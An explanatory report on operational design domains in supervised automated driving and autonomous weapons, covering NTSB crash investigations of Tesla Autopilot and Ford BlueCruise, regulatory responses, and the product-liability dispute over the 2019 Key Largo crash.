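# Operational design domain limits and foreseeable misuse in human-supervised autonomous systems

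## Operational design domains, supervisors and foreseeable misuse

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which a developer has designed an autonomous system. For a car, these include road type, speed and weather; for a weapon, they include the type of target and its surroundings. The idea matters most for human-supervised autonomous systems, which act by themselves while a supervisor, such as a driver, pilot or weapon operator, watches and stands ready to correct or stop them. Many such systems keep running outside their design conditions, and supervisors may not notice or may have taken the system there on purpose. Since a fatal crash in 2016, American crash investigators and carmakers have argued over whether developers must prevent this or may simply warn supervisors and leave the choice to them. A similar argument is part of the debate on autonomous weapons.

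The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, a document by the engineering association SAE International (2021) whose terms regulators and carmakers use. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function". These can include place, time of day, weather, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. One example in J3016 is a driverless vehicle for use only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. The manufacturer sets the ODD, sometimes for commercial as well as technical reasons. A system has a single ODD made up of many variables, and it works as designed only when all of them are within bounds.

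### A lane-keeping system, and a trip that leaves its conditions

Take a car that can steer itself within its lane and hold its speed on a motorway. Its design conditions might read as follows:

- **Road:** a mapped motorway with entry and exit ramps and no crossing traffic, with lanes wide enough and curves gentle enough for the steering.
- **Speed:** up to 80 mph.
- **Lane markings:** visible on both sides of the lane.
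- **Weather:** no rain, fog or snow heavy enough to spoil visibility.
- **Driver:** looking at the road ahead and ready to take over.

Most of this list is real. The conditions on road, speed, markings and gaze apply to the hands-free mode of Ford's BlueCruise on a 2022 Mustang Mach-E. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes them in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), its report on two crashes. The weather condition is one that Tesla gave for Autopilot, according to *Highly Automated Vehicles* (Sumwalt, 2019), testimony to the US Senate by the board's then chairman.

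Suppose a driver joins the motorway on a clear evening, settles at 70 mph and switches the system on. All five conditions hold. After some miles the car crosses a patch of worn paint where the lane lines briefly vanish. This need not count as leaving the ODD. SAE International describes a more automated system that uses its map and the vehicle in front to bridge such a gap, and hands over to a person only when the lines stay hidden for longer. Then rain sets in and gradually becomes heavy. The road is still of the right type, but the weather condition no longer holds, and there was no obvious moment when the driver should have switched the system off.

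The rain passes, and a few miles later the motorway becomes an ordinary main road with junctions where lorries cross. The paint is fresh, the speed is moderate and the driver is watching. Four of the five conditions hold, but the car is outside its ODD because the road type is wrong. If the developer has included geofencing, a built-in limit that allows a function only at mapped locations, the automatic steering becomes unavailable. Without it, the steering keeps working because it needs only good lane markings. Autopilot worked that way when Sumwalt testified. Tesla's instructions confined it to divided highways without cross traffic, but drivers could engage it on any road with adequate markings. Ford's car had both designs. The hands-free mode was available only on mapped motorways, while a second mode, which required hands on the wheel, had no restriction on road type and ran up to 113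 mph.

Staying inside the ODD does not by itself make the car safe. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control did not slow for a vehicle that its sensors had never registered as moving. Ford chose this because signs and bridges can look like stopped cars to the sensors, and braking hard for a bridge is also dangerous. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the separate automatic emergency braking function to react to a stationary car at night and at high speed either. So between 65 and 80 mph, the car could meet every condition of its ODD and still drive into a stopped vehicle unless the driver braked. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph threshold.

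### The levels of driving automation

That gap is deliberate. The SAE levels classify driving features by how they divide the work between person and machine, which makes clear who fills the gap.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | When the system cannot cope | Design conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited; system need not enforce them |
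| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited; system need not enforce them |
| 3 | System | System | Person takes over on request | Limited; system enforces them |
| 4 | System | System | System brings the car to a safe state | Limited; system enforces them |
| 5 | System | System | System brings the car to a safe state | Unlimited |

The investigators described BlueCruise and Autopilot as Level 2, or partial driving automation. A Level 2 system cannot recognise or respond to some events, and the developer relies on the driver to deal with them. The driver is therefore part of the design, and neither system is designed to drive without the driver's attention.

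The manufacturer assigns a car's automation level, and no test can establish it, because it records how driving is meant to be divided between the person and the system. The level doesn't change if the person neglects their role. In SAE International's example, someone asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car is still, for the purposes of classification, the person who must take over on request. This convention is sensible for engineers, but it means that a car's level is not evidence of what its driver is actually doing.

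### Approving and vetoing in weapons

Weapons have design conditions as well. A gun designed to shoot down missiles over open sea is outside those conditions if its crew switches it on beside a busy air route. The supervisor's role varies more in weapons than in cars, and the most important difference is whether the person approves attacks or vetoes them. Some weapons propose a target and fire only if a person agrees, while others fire unless a person stops them. If the supervisor is distracted, the first kind doesn't fire but the second does. A Level 2 driver has the veto role, since the car keeps going until the driver intervenes.

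A veto is useful only if there is time to use it. The time budget runs from the first sign of a problem to the last moment when a correction can work, and for a defensive weapon it may be seconds. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36, and one definition it cites requires informed choices within an adequate time.

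Official terms for autonomous weapons are less settled than those for cars. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The United States has its own definition in a Pentagon directive, the current version of which is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Broadly, in American usage, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets a person has selected, while an operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets but a person can still stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse these categories.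 The wording is also under revision. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

The directive's guidelines are meant to reduce the likelihood and harm of unintended engagements, which are attacks on people or objects that the operators did not intend to attack. The causes it lists include human error, failures in the interaction between person and machine, software faults and enemy hacking.

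### Three kinds of misuse

People use "misuse" for at least three different things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Drivers sometimes use automated systems outside the conditions they were designed for. In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry that was crossing the highway at a junction without signals, although Tesla's instructions ruled out roads with cross traffic. A Tesla Model 3 crashed in very similar circumstances at Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. Geofencing directly addresses this kind of misuse.

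Drivers can supervise a system poorly even inside its operational design domain. In February 2024, a Ford in hands-free mode struck a stationary car on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph. Ford allowed the system on that road, so a geofence would not have prevented the crash. In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the road for a total of one second, in three glances, and at the car's central screen for the other four. The car had a driver monitoring system, which uses a camera to infer from the eyes and head whether the driver is attentive. It classed a driver as distracted after five continuous seconds of looking away, and each brief glance at the road restarted the count.

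Some drivers deliberately defeat safeguards, for example by hanging a weight on the steering wheel so that the sensor registers a hand. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, now tests whether cars resist this trick. Switching off a safety function is different if the developer has provided the switch. Ford let drivers disable automatic emergency braking while BlueCruise was running, so a driver who did so would have been using an option Ford provided, even though it was unwise.

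Some crashes fit more than one category. At Williston the driver was on a kind of road the system was not designed for and had also stopped paying attention. In March 2024 another Ford in hands-free mode hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia and killed two people. Its driver had been drinking and was doing about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. She also seems to have been holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators re-created that position, the monitoring camera classed a driver staring at the phone as looking through the windscreen. The NTSB thought she probably held the phone there to avoid alerts, which would put the case somewhere between poor supervision and defeat of a safeguard. Yet the narrowed lanes were still within Ford's geographic limits, and 72 mph was below the system's 80 mph ceiling, as Ford had not made keeping to the speed limit a condition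 of use.

The NTSB uses "overreliance" both for failing to monitor a system and for using it in conditions it was not designed for, which can obscure the difference between the two.

### What makes misuse foreseeable

Foreseeable misuse is use that the developer did not intend but that predictable human behaviour can produce. Standards and statutes define it more tightly, but even in this plain sense, misuse can be foreseeable and still be the user's fault. Foreseeability depends on what the developer could have expected across all users, which does not settle how much any one of them is to blame. Drink-driving is a crime, and the Philadelphia driver had no excuse for it. But crashes involving a drunk driver accounted for roughly 30 to 32 per cent of American road deaths from 2020 to 2023, so a carmaker can be sure that some of its customers will drive drunk, with or without automation.

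Poor supervision is especially predictable because of automation complacency, the decline in a person's monitoring of a system that usually works. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* uses the term for everything from unintended mind-wandering to a deliberate decision to do something else, such as the driver in an earlier Tesla crash who was playing a game on his phone. Paid supervisors also become complacent. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the employee in the driver's seat was looking at her phone. The NTSB attributed the crash to her failure to watch the road and named Uber's lack of adequate measures against complacency as a contributing cause.

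Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. A complacent driver does not see the lorry, whereas a biased driver sees it but assumes that the car has detected it too. For weapons, complacency is generally the greater worry where the operator has only a veto, and bias where the operator must approve each target and gets used to agreeing.

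### Who must keep the system within its conditions?

The central dispute is whether the developer, the supervisor or the deploying authority carries this duty. The NTSB has held since its Williston investigation that developers should build the limits into the system. Tesla told the board that such limits do not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. The US military places the duty on the commanders and operators who authorise, direct or operate a weapon. They must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). A fourth camp, concerned only with weapons, trusts none of these parties to judge case by case and wants a treaty or the company that supplies the technology to set fixed limits on use.

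J3016 cannot settle the matter, because SAE International presents its levels as descriptions, not requirements. The document gives Tesla's position some support, since at Level 2 the driver decides when it is appropriate to switch the system on. The other half of Tesla's reply is harder to reconcile with J3016, which gives every level from 1 to 4, including Level 2, a limited ODD. J3016 leaves open whether anything in the car must enforce those limits.

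## The view that limits must be built into the system

The argument for built-in limits took shape in the NTSB's investigation of the 2016 Williston crash. On 7 May, a lorry turned left across US Highway 27A in front of a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot. The car passed under the trailer, which tore off its roof, and its driver died. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car was travelling at 74 mph in a 65 mph zone and did not brake. The driver had last touched the controls 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, to raise the cruising speed. Autopilot did not detect the lorry. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, later tested a Model S and a rival car, and neither responded effectively to traffic crossing its path.

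Tesla said in the owner's manual that the steering function was intended for "highways and limited-access roads", and on the next page narrowed this to roads with entry and exit ramps. US-27A has four lanes and a central reservation but no ramps, and side roads join it at junctions. An owner who read only the first sentence might well have thought that a road called US Highway 27A qualified. The ten pages on driver assistance contained 16 warnings and four cautions.

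Tesla's software already used a commercial map to sort roads into "preferred" and "non-preferred". The driver spent the first part of his trip on State Road 24, which has no central divider, and there the software capped Autopilot at 5 mph above the speed limit. US-27A counted as preferred, so the cap rose to 90 mph, even though the road had crossing traffic, which Autopilot could not detect. Tesla used the type of road to decide how fast Autopilot could go, but not whether it should run at all.

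The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention, which resulted from relying too heavily on automation. It named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it let the car driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. The board investigates accidents to prevent more of them, not to apportion blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in claims for damages. The board can therefore ask a developer to act without denying that the driver was at fault.

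### Why the NTSB puts the duty on the developer

The argument starts with how people behave when a machine does most of a job. Autopilot was active for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, during which the steering wheel sensor registered the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. The longest gap was nearly six minutes. The sensor registered his hands seven times and the car displayed seven visual warnings, which suggests that he mostly touched the wheel when prompted. The NTSB cited research going back to the early 1990s on how poorly people monitor automation, rather than treating this as one man's carelessness.

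In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, Jennifer Homendy, the board's current chair, cited a 2001 study in which air traffic controllers who only monitored the airspace were worse at spotting conflicts between aircraft than controllers who were actively directing it. The gap was wider in heavy traffic. Drivers get no training comparable to the controllers'. Homendy added that she avoids lane centring in her own car because "I will get distracted".

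Instructions do little to change this. In one study of everyday driving that the NTSB cites, drivers using systems that require hands on the wheel triggered a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. Drivers can also come to disregard what the manual taught them after watching the car handle the same quiet, straight road many times.

The board has not been consistent about how much drivers understand. In 2017 it concluded that the Williston driver's use of Autopilot showed a "lack of understanding of system limitations". In 2026 it wrote that unfamiliarity with the system had not been a factor in any of its investigations of partial automation. In both accounts the manual failed to prevent misuse, because the driver either never absorbed it or knew the rules and ignored them. But if ignorance were the main problem, better teaching would be a cheaper remedy than re-engineering the car.

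The NTSB believes a Level 2 system needs enforced design conditions at least as much as a more highly automated one, because the Level 2 system has more limitations. The developer knows the conditions because it wrote them, and it can use the car's satellite positioning and map to help enforce them. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety told NHTSA that automated systems should enforce their own design conditions and not depend on users to do it. The NTSB agreed, concluding that without automatic restrictions "the risk of driver misuse remains".

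These facts establish a duty only when combined with the principle that whoever can most reliably remove a predictable risk should be responsible for doing so, even if someone else would be to blame for the accident. Tesla rejects that principle for Level 2 systems.

Developers can also enforce limits more easily for some conditions than for others. A car can look up a road's type on a map, but a map does not show low sun or blowing dust. In 2024 NHTSA wrote to Tesla about four crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions that included glare, fog and airborne dust. It suspected that the drivers did not know they were responsible for selecting the operational design domain. It also asked whether the car gave them enough information to recognise, in real time, that conditions had exceeded the system's capability. To enforce a limit in conditions like these, the system must detect when it is having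 difficulty, which is much harder to engineer than a geofence.

### Two recommendations, still open

After its Williston investigation, the NTSB made two recommendations on design conditions. In H-17-41, it asked six manufacturers of Level 2 cars (Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo) to build in safeguards that confine their systems to the conditions they were designed for. In H-17-38, it asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that manufacturers had done so. The NTSB has no regulatory authority and can only make recommendations, as PBS's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* explains.

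After the crash, Tesla began using the type of road to adjust how soon Autopilot's hands-off alert appeared, but not, as the board wanted, to determine whether Autopilot would run. Four years after the recommendation, Homendy wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that she was "deeply concerned" at the company's "inaction", according to IndustryWeek's *US Officials Slam Tesla Over Inaction on Safety Upgrades*.

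NHTSA rejected the board's recommendation twice. In its first reply, NHTSA (2018) stressed the need to educate drivers about what their systems can do, planned no further action and asked the board to close the matter. In a second, fuller reply, NHTSA (2020) called the goal "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical" and unlikely to change the technology on offer. Design conditions include speed, road type, weather, light and traffic, among others. Level 2 systems differ widely, and manufacturers can change them with software updates after sale. Federal standards must by law be objective and practicable, and the agency doubted that any single method could meet that test for every system and condition. It also argued that drivers, who must pay attention throughout, are the ones who manage the conditions.

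It argued in part that geofencing would hinder testing, because a system that runs only on mapped public roads cannot be tested safely on a track. That seems a minor obstacle, as a manufacturer could presumably add a test track to its map. The wider objection is sound against a single test for everything, but much weaker against a test for road type or speed alone. The NTSB (2021) told the agency in comments that Level 2 systems could already identify the type of road they were on and determine whether it was suitable.

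H-17-38 and H-17-41 both appear to be open still. The NTSB's summary page gives a closing date of September 2024 for a companion recommendation, H-17-43, but none for these two. An undated NHTSA list also shows H-17-38 as open. In March 2026 the NTSB closed six older recommendations on data recording and driver monitoring, most of them because it was replacing them with new ones, but not these two.

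### What Ford's limits prevented, and what they allowed

Ford made no Level 2 cars in 2017, so it never received H-17-41, but it built much of what the board had asked of other companies into BlueCruise. The two fatal crashes of early 2024 show what can still go wrong when a developer enforces a limit on where its system runs.

In San Antonio, at 9:48 pm on 24 February, the Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone when it hit a stationary Honda, killing the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia, at 3:16 am on 3 March, the Ford was travelling at 72.4 mph when it hit a stationary vehicle in roadworks, where the limit had dropped from 55 to 45 mph. The NTSB found no braking or steering by the driver or the system before either impact. In both cases the car in front had swerved around the stationary vehicle moments earlier, so a driver who was watching could avoid it, but only narrowly. In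 Philadelphia, the driver who swerved then lost control and hit the barriers.

The board attributed the San Antonio crash to the driver's distraction, probably by the navigation display, and traced that distraction to overreliance on the automation. It found that the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed, as did the Honda's position in the middle of the motorway. It blamed the Philadelphia crash on impairment by alcohol, perhaps worsened by cannabis, along with probable phone use and misuse of the automation. Speed also contributed to that crash, as did a decision by Ford that left its speed management not properly integrated with its partial automation.

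Ford's limits, as the board described them, were a mixture of firm and loose.

| Condition | What Ford enforced | What Ford still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Hands-free mode only on mapped motorways | Hands-required mode on most roads with suitable lane markings |
| Top speed | 80 mph in hands-free mode | 113 mph in hands-required mode |
| Posted speed limit | Nothing, unless the driver turned on a speed-limit feature | Up to 20 mph over the limit with the feature on |
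| Roadworks | Lane closures and narrowing usually ended hands-free mode | Hands-free driving where lanes stayed wide enough, even if the speed limit fell |
| Automatic emergency braking | On by default whenever the car started | The driver could switch it off and keep using BlueCruise |

The board praised the geofence because it keeps the hands-free mode off unsuitable roads without depending on the driver to follow instructions. A similar limit on Autopilot would have prevented its use on US-27A, if Tesla's map had classified the road correctly.

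The speed limits were much less effective. Ford's speed-limit feature, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, reads the posted limit from a map and road signs and adjusts the car's speed to match. It was optional, and the Philadelphia car was going too fast for it to have been on. Even if Ford had required it, a driver who chose the most permissive setting could have approached the stopped cars at 65 mph in a 45 mph zone. The NTSB judged that at 45 mph the collision warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash. A car at 72.4 mph has about 2.6 times the kinetic energy it has at 45 mph.

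A tighter setting would also have given the cruise control some chance of reacting to a stationary vehicle. Below 65 mph, Ford's system can brake for one if its sensors detect it with enough confidence. With a tolerance of 5 mph, the car would have entered the roadworks at no more than 50 mph.

If a driver in hands-free mode accelerates past the 80 mph ceiling, the car keeps steering but switches to the hands-required mode, which has a ceiling of 113 mph. The board called that ceiling "clearly excessive" because it is far above the speeds that emergency braking systems can handle, including systems that meet a forthcoming federal standard. The higher ceiling played no part in either crash.

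Neither driver had switched off emergency braking, but the NTSB objected to the option because it removes a layer of protection when the driver may be paying less attention. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has found that collision warning and emergency braking together halve rear-end crashes, so a driver who turns the braking off loses substantial protection.

In both crashes, the car was within Ford's limits and met an obstacle it was unlikely to handle. This exposes a weakness in the 2017 recommendation, H-17-41. Under it, manufacturers should confine a system to the conditions they designed it for, but they also decide what those conditions are. A company could comply fully by declaring a broad operational design domain and enforcing it.

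The board's newer recommendations would partly close this gap. In letters sent in April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on partial automation that include maximum speeds "based on overall system capabilities". It asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, and to set speed tolerances that suit the system's capabilities and the complexity of the road. A limit would then have to match what the system can do, which is more demanding than matching what its maker has declared.

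The recommendations are narrower than the board's criticisms. The board counted hands-free driving in roadworks with reduced speed limits as a deficiency but did not ask Ford to prohibit it. It also warned that drivers could use the hands-required mode on unsuitable roads but did not ask for a geofence to prevent this. Guidelines would not be binding, although the board noted that carmakers had come to accept NHTSA's earlier voluntary guidelines on distracting displays.

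Setting limits by capability requires a way to measure capability, and Euro NCAP, the European safety rating programme, provides one for stationary vehicles. It began assessing cruise control in 2024, and its tests include approaching a stationary car at up to 130 km/h (81 mph). Neither NHTSA's rating programme nor the two American consumer ratings of Level 2 systems covers this scenario. Both consumer ratings had placed BlueCruise favourably against its competitors.

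### The UN rules used in Europe

American manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards, none of which covers the conditions a Level 2 system is designed for. In Europe, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, and it relies largely on technical regulations agreed at the United Nations. The regulations for two kinds of automation come close to the NTSB's position, one more than the other.

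UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, covers Level 3 systems, which drive without the driver watching the road. Drivers can activate them only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The 2020 text capped the speed at 60 km/h (37 mph), and amendments in 2022 raised the cap to 130 km/h (81 mph). The car must also be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed up to the system's maximum, which BlueCruise could not have done at 80 mph. The rule therefore limits the system's speed to what the car can handle, as the NTSB now recommends for Level 2.

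UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers Level 2 driver control assistance systems. It requires the manufacturer to define the boundaries within which each feature works, explain to the approval authority how the system responds to them, and guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse. The manufacturer has considerable freedom in setting the boundaries but must justify them to the authority before the car goes on sale. The regulation has no equivalent list of permitted roads, and assistance can be approved for ordinary roads as well as motorways. Later amendments have extended the manoeuvres that these systems may perform.

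The two regulations differ because the driver's role differs. Regulators have set the operating conditions themselves for systems that do not need a driver to watch the road. They have left more to the manufacturer and the driver when the driver must supervise, even though the NTSB's evidence suggests that a supervising driver is unlikely to watch the road well.

### Objections to built-in limits

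A geofence takes automatic steering away from people who may use it responsibly, such as someone who drives a long rural road every day with both hands on the wheel, because other drivers misuse it. Whether this also reduces safety depends on whether partial automation prevents crashes. Tesla said after Williston that Autopilot "significantly increases safety" (Insurance Journal, *Tesla ‘Operational Limitations’ Cited for ‘Major Role’ in Crash by Safety Board*, 2017). But Homendy cites a 2024 finding by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates, and that the systems are mainly a convenience.

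If that is right, the rural driver loses some comfort but little or no protection. A geofence need not affect emergency braking or collision warnings, which do prevent crashes. But the Institute's finding also does not show that partial automation makes crashes more common, so it gives no reason to expect geofencing to reduce deaths by much. The NTSB's case rests on a small number of investigated crashes and on research into attention, which are good evidence of how these accidents happen but not of how many a limit would prevent.

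Maps also go out of date. In Philadelphia, Ford's map listed the speed limit as 55 mph, while the signs at the roadworks showed 45. Ford's system is supposed to use the camera's reading when it differs from the map, and the NTSB thought the camera should have been able to read the signs. The NTSB could not check this because Ford's cars do not record which limit the system has detected or whether the speed-limit feature is on. Investigators had to infer from the car's speed that the feature was off. A developer that relies on built-in limits needs to record how they operate so that investigators can tell after a crash whether they worked.

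An outdated map can block the system on a suitable road, which inconveniences the driver. It can also permit the system on a road that has become unsuitable, but this leaves the driver no worse off than having no geofence, unless the geofence has led the driver to trust the system more.

A system that works only on certain roads may give drivers the impression that those roads have been checked and found safe. Ford's name for its approved motorways, "Blue Zones", may reinforce that impression. Drivers form very different views of similar systems. In a survey of owners of cars from three manufacturers, the share who were comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 per cent, and the more comfortable owners reported doing more activities other than driving. But the survey compared whole systems, with different steering, alerts and marketing, so it cannot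 show how much a geofence contributes to overconfidence.

The NTSB responds that limits on place and speed are not enough, and that developers should also design systems that keep the driver involved. One method is to let the driver and the car steer together. The car then holds its lane a little less precisely, and drivers are less tempted to stop paying attention because they can feel this. Ford's BlueCruise allowed shared steering, but neither driver was using it before the crashes. In the research the board cites, this benefit appears only in systems that require hands on the wheel, and in Ford's cars the hands-on mode was the one without a geofence.

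## The view that a warned operator is responsible, and how courts have answered it

Tesla disagrees with the NTSB about who should enforce the limits. It holds that a driver who knows a system's limits, and who has to watch the road anyway, should decide where to use it. Tesla (2025) argues this most fully in a motion it filed after a Miami jury ordered it to pay $243 million over a fatal crash. The driver had been using Autopilot on a road that the owner's manual ruled out.

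### The case for leaving the choice to the driver

Autopilot steers by the lane markings its cameras detect, and Tesla says a driver working with it can allow for changing weather and traffic, while a list of approved roads cannot. This is a good argument about rain or low sun, which the driver can see and a map does not show, but a poor one about road type, because a junction is in the same place every day.

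The driver is also the person in control. SAE International lets the driver of a Level 2 car decide when to switch the system on, and traffic law imposes the same duties whether the system is on or off. Even an expert for the plaintiffs in the Miami case agreed that in the last five seconds the driver was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

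Tesla had also told drivers the rules. Owners had to enable the steering function on the touchscreen while parked. Each time they engaged it, the car displayed a message telling them to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The manual limited the function to highways and limited-access roads, ruled out using it where there might be pedestrians or cyclists, and mentioned the risk of death.

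Tesla regards Autopilot as a safety feature, so it considers that a geofence would make careful drivers less safe, although the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crash figures do not support this. The company also says a geofence would have restricted its data collection to approved roads. That might have slowed improvements for future drivers, but it gives the current driver no reason to want the system running on an unsuitable road.

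*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, makes a wider economic argument. The Chamber argues that Tesla could have reduced its legal risk by offering no driver assistance at all, since nobody claims that every car needs a geofence. If courts punish companies for adding a helpful feature without every possible safeguard, it says, companies will add fewer such features. But automatic steering also adds a risk of complacency, because it gives drivers more reason to stop watching the road, and the plaintiffs wanted Tesla to control that risk.

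Tesla's view fits best when a driver actively overrides the system. In July 2026 the NTSB found that a driver in Texas had done so by pressing the accelerator. Few people would want a car whose accelerator did not respond when pressed, and a geofence would have switched off automatic steering but left the accelerator working.

### Defects, misuse and warnings in product liability law

American courts have dealt with this dispute mainly through product liability, a branch of state law that rarely applies to the makers of military weapons. Under strict liability, injured people must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but they need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. Florida, where the Miami case arose, has two tests for a defective design, and a plaintiff can use either or both.

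Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it "fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect" when someone uses it as intended or in a way the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Tesla and the Chamber argue that no ordinary buyer in 2019 expected a car to restrict where its driver assistance would work. This argument seems to misapply the test, which concerns how safely a product performs, not which features it has. A buyer who had never heard of geofencing might still expect a car on Autopilot not to drive through a junction into a parked vehicle. It is harder to say whether that expectation was reasonable given the warnings.

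The risk-utility test requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and to show that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The plaintiffs pointed to Cadillac's Super Cruise, which already had a geofence. Tesla replied that more than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019 and only one, the Cadillac CT6, geofenced it. The CT6's system was also hands-free, whereas Autopilot required hands on the wheel. This distinction was not just a legal argument, since Ford later made it too in BlueCruise.

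Florida law also requires juries to consider the "state of the art of scientific and technical knowledge" when the manufacturer made the product. Tesla treats this largely as a question of what other carmakers were doing. But a feature that one company was already selling was evidently within the technical knowledge of the time, even if most competitors had not adopted it.

Misuse is not a complete defence. Florida's consumer-expectation test covers reasonably foreseeable use as well as intended use, so a manufacturer cannot defeat a claim merely by showing that the user ignored the instructions. Even when the misuse was foreseeable, the plaintiff must still show that the design was unreasonably dangerous. Florida courts have repeatedly held that a manufacturer does not insure against every foreseeable accident, because almost any product can injure someone who misuses it.

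The American Law Institute's Restatements of Torts, summaries of American law that courts often follow, differ on whether a warning can make up for a design that the manufacturer could have made safer. Under a comment to section 402A of the Restatement (Second), from 1965, a seller may assume that users will read and heed a warning, and a product that is safe when they do is not defective. Tesla's position is close to this. By contrast, under the comments to section 2 of the Restatement (Third), from 1998, a manufacturer that can reasonably design a risk out of a product should generally do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. One reason given is that users may be inattentive or may never see the warning.

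The difference matters a great deal for partial automation, where inattention is the main danger, because a warning to pay attention works only if the driver is attentive enough to follow it. Florida has not fully adopted the newer Restatement. In 2015 its supreme court kept the consumer-expectation test and declined to require proof of an alternative design in every case. But the judge in the Miami case considered the design and the warnings as separate claims, so Tesla could not defeat the design claim by pointing to its manual.

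### The Key Largo crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee left work in Boca Raton in his Tesla Model S to drive about 100 miles home to Key Largo. He was on the phone to American Airlines, trying to book a flight, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Autopilot was on, and he was driving on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road with no central divider. Pedestrians use the road, and vehicles often stop beside it.

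Tesla's software had capped the cruise control at 45 mph because the car was not on a highway or limited-access road. McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62 mph. This suspended the cruise control but left the automatic steering on, and the car displayed an alert that the cruise control would not brake. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who died, and Dillon Angulo, who was seriously injured.

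McGee later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At 62 mph, that gave him about 11 seconds. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot disengaged itself 1.65 seconds before impact and displayed a visual alert.

Tesla says the car did not act on the detections because they came from a "shadow mode" that collected data for developing future features and could not brake or steer. It also says that carmakers in 2019 designed emergency braking to react only to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, because a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for things that are not there. Ford gave a similar reason for its cruise control's failure to react to stationary vehicles at high speed. McGee was also pressing the accelerator at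 the time, and the parties disagreed about whether that had disabled emergency braking altogether.

McGee's evidence helped both sides. He knew the car could not drive itself, and that stopping at signs was his job. But he also described Autopilot as a "copilot" and said he had expected it to avoid crashes, including with parked cars. A person can accept responsibility for a task and still expect help with it, and that expectation can make them less careful.

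### What the judge let the jury decide

The victims' side sued Tesla and, separately, McGee, who settled. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom allowed the claims against Tesla of defective design and inadequate warning to go to trial. She dismissed a claim that Tesla had built this particular car wrongly, because nothing suggested that it differed from the intended design, and a claim of negligent misrepresentation, because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla had said.

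The first of the plaintiffs' two main theories of defective design was that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot outside its operational design domain. They cited Super Cruise and the NTSB's recommendation after Williston, arguing that the board would not have asked for something technically impossible. That inference is fairly weak, but the car provided better evidence. Tesla says it did not build Autopilot around maps and that a geofence would have been of little use, yet the software had identified Card Sound Road as a type of road that called for a lower speed. As at Williston, Tesla used the type of road to limit Autopilot's speed, but not to determine whether it could run.

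The plaintiffs' other theory was that Tesla had recorded McGee's misuse through driver monitoring and done little to restrict it. If a driver ignored repeated alerts to pay attention, the car recorded a "strikeout" and disabled Autopilot, but the driver could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the trip that ended in the crash. When he crashed, he was one chime away from another strikeout.

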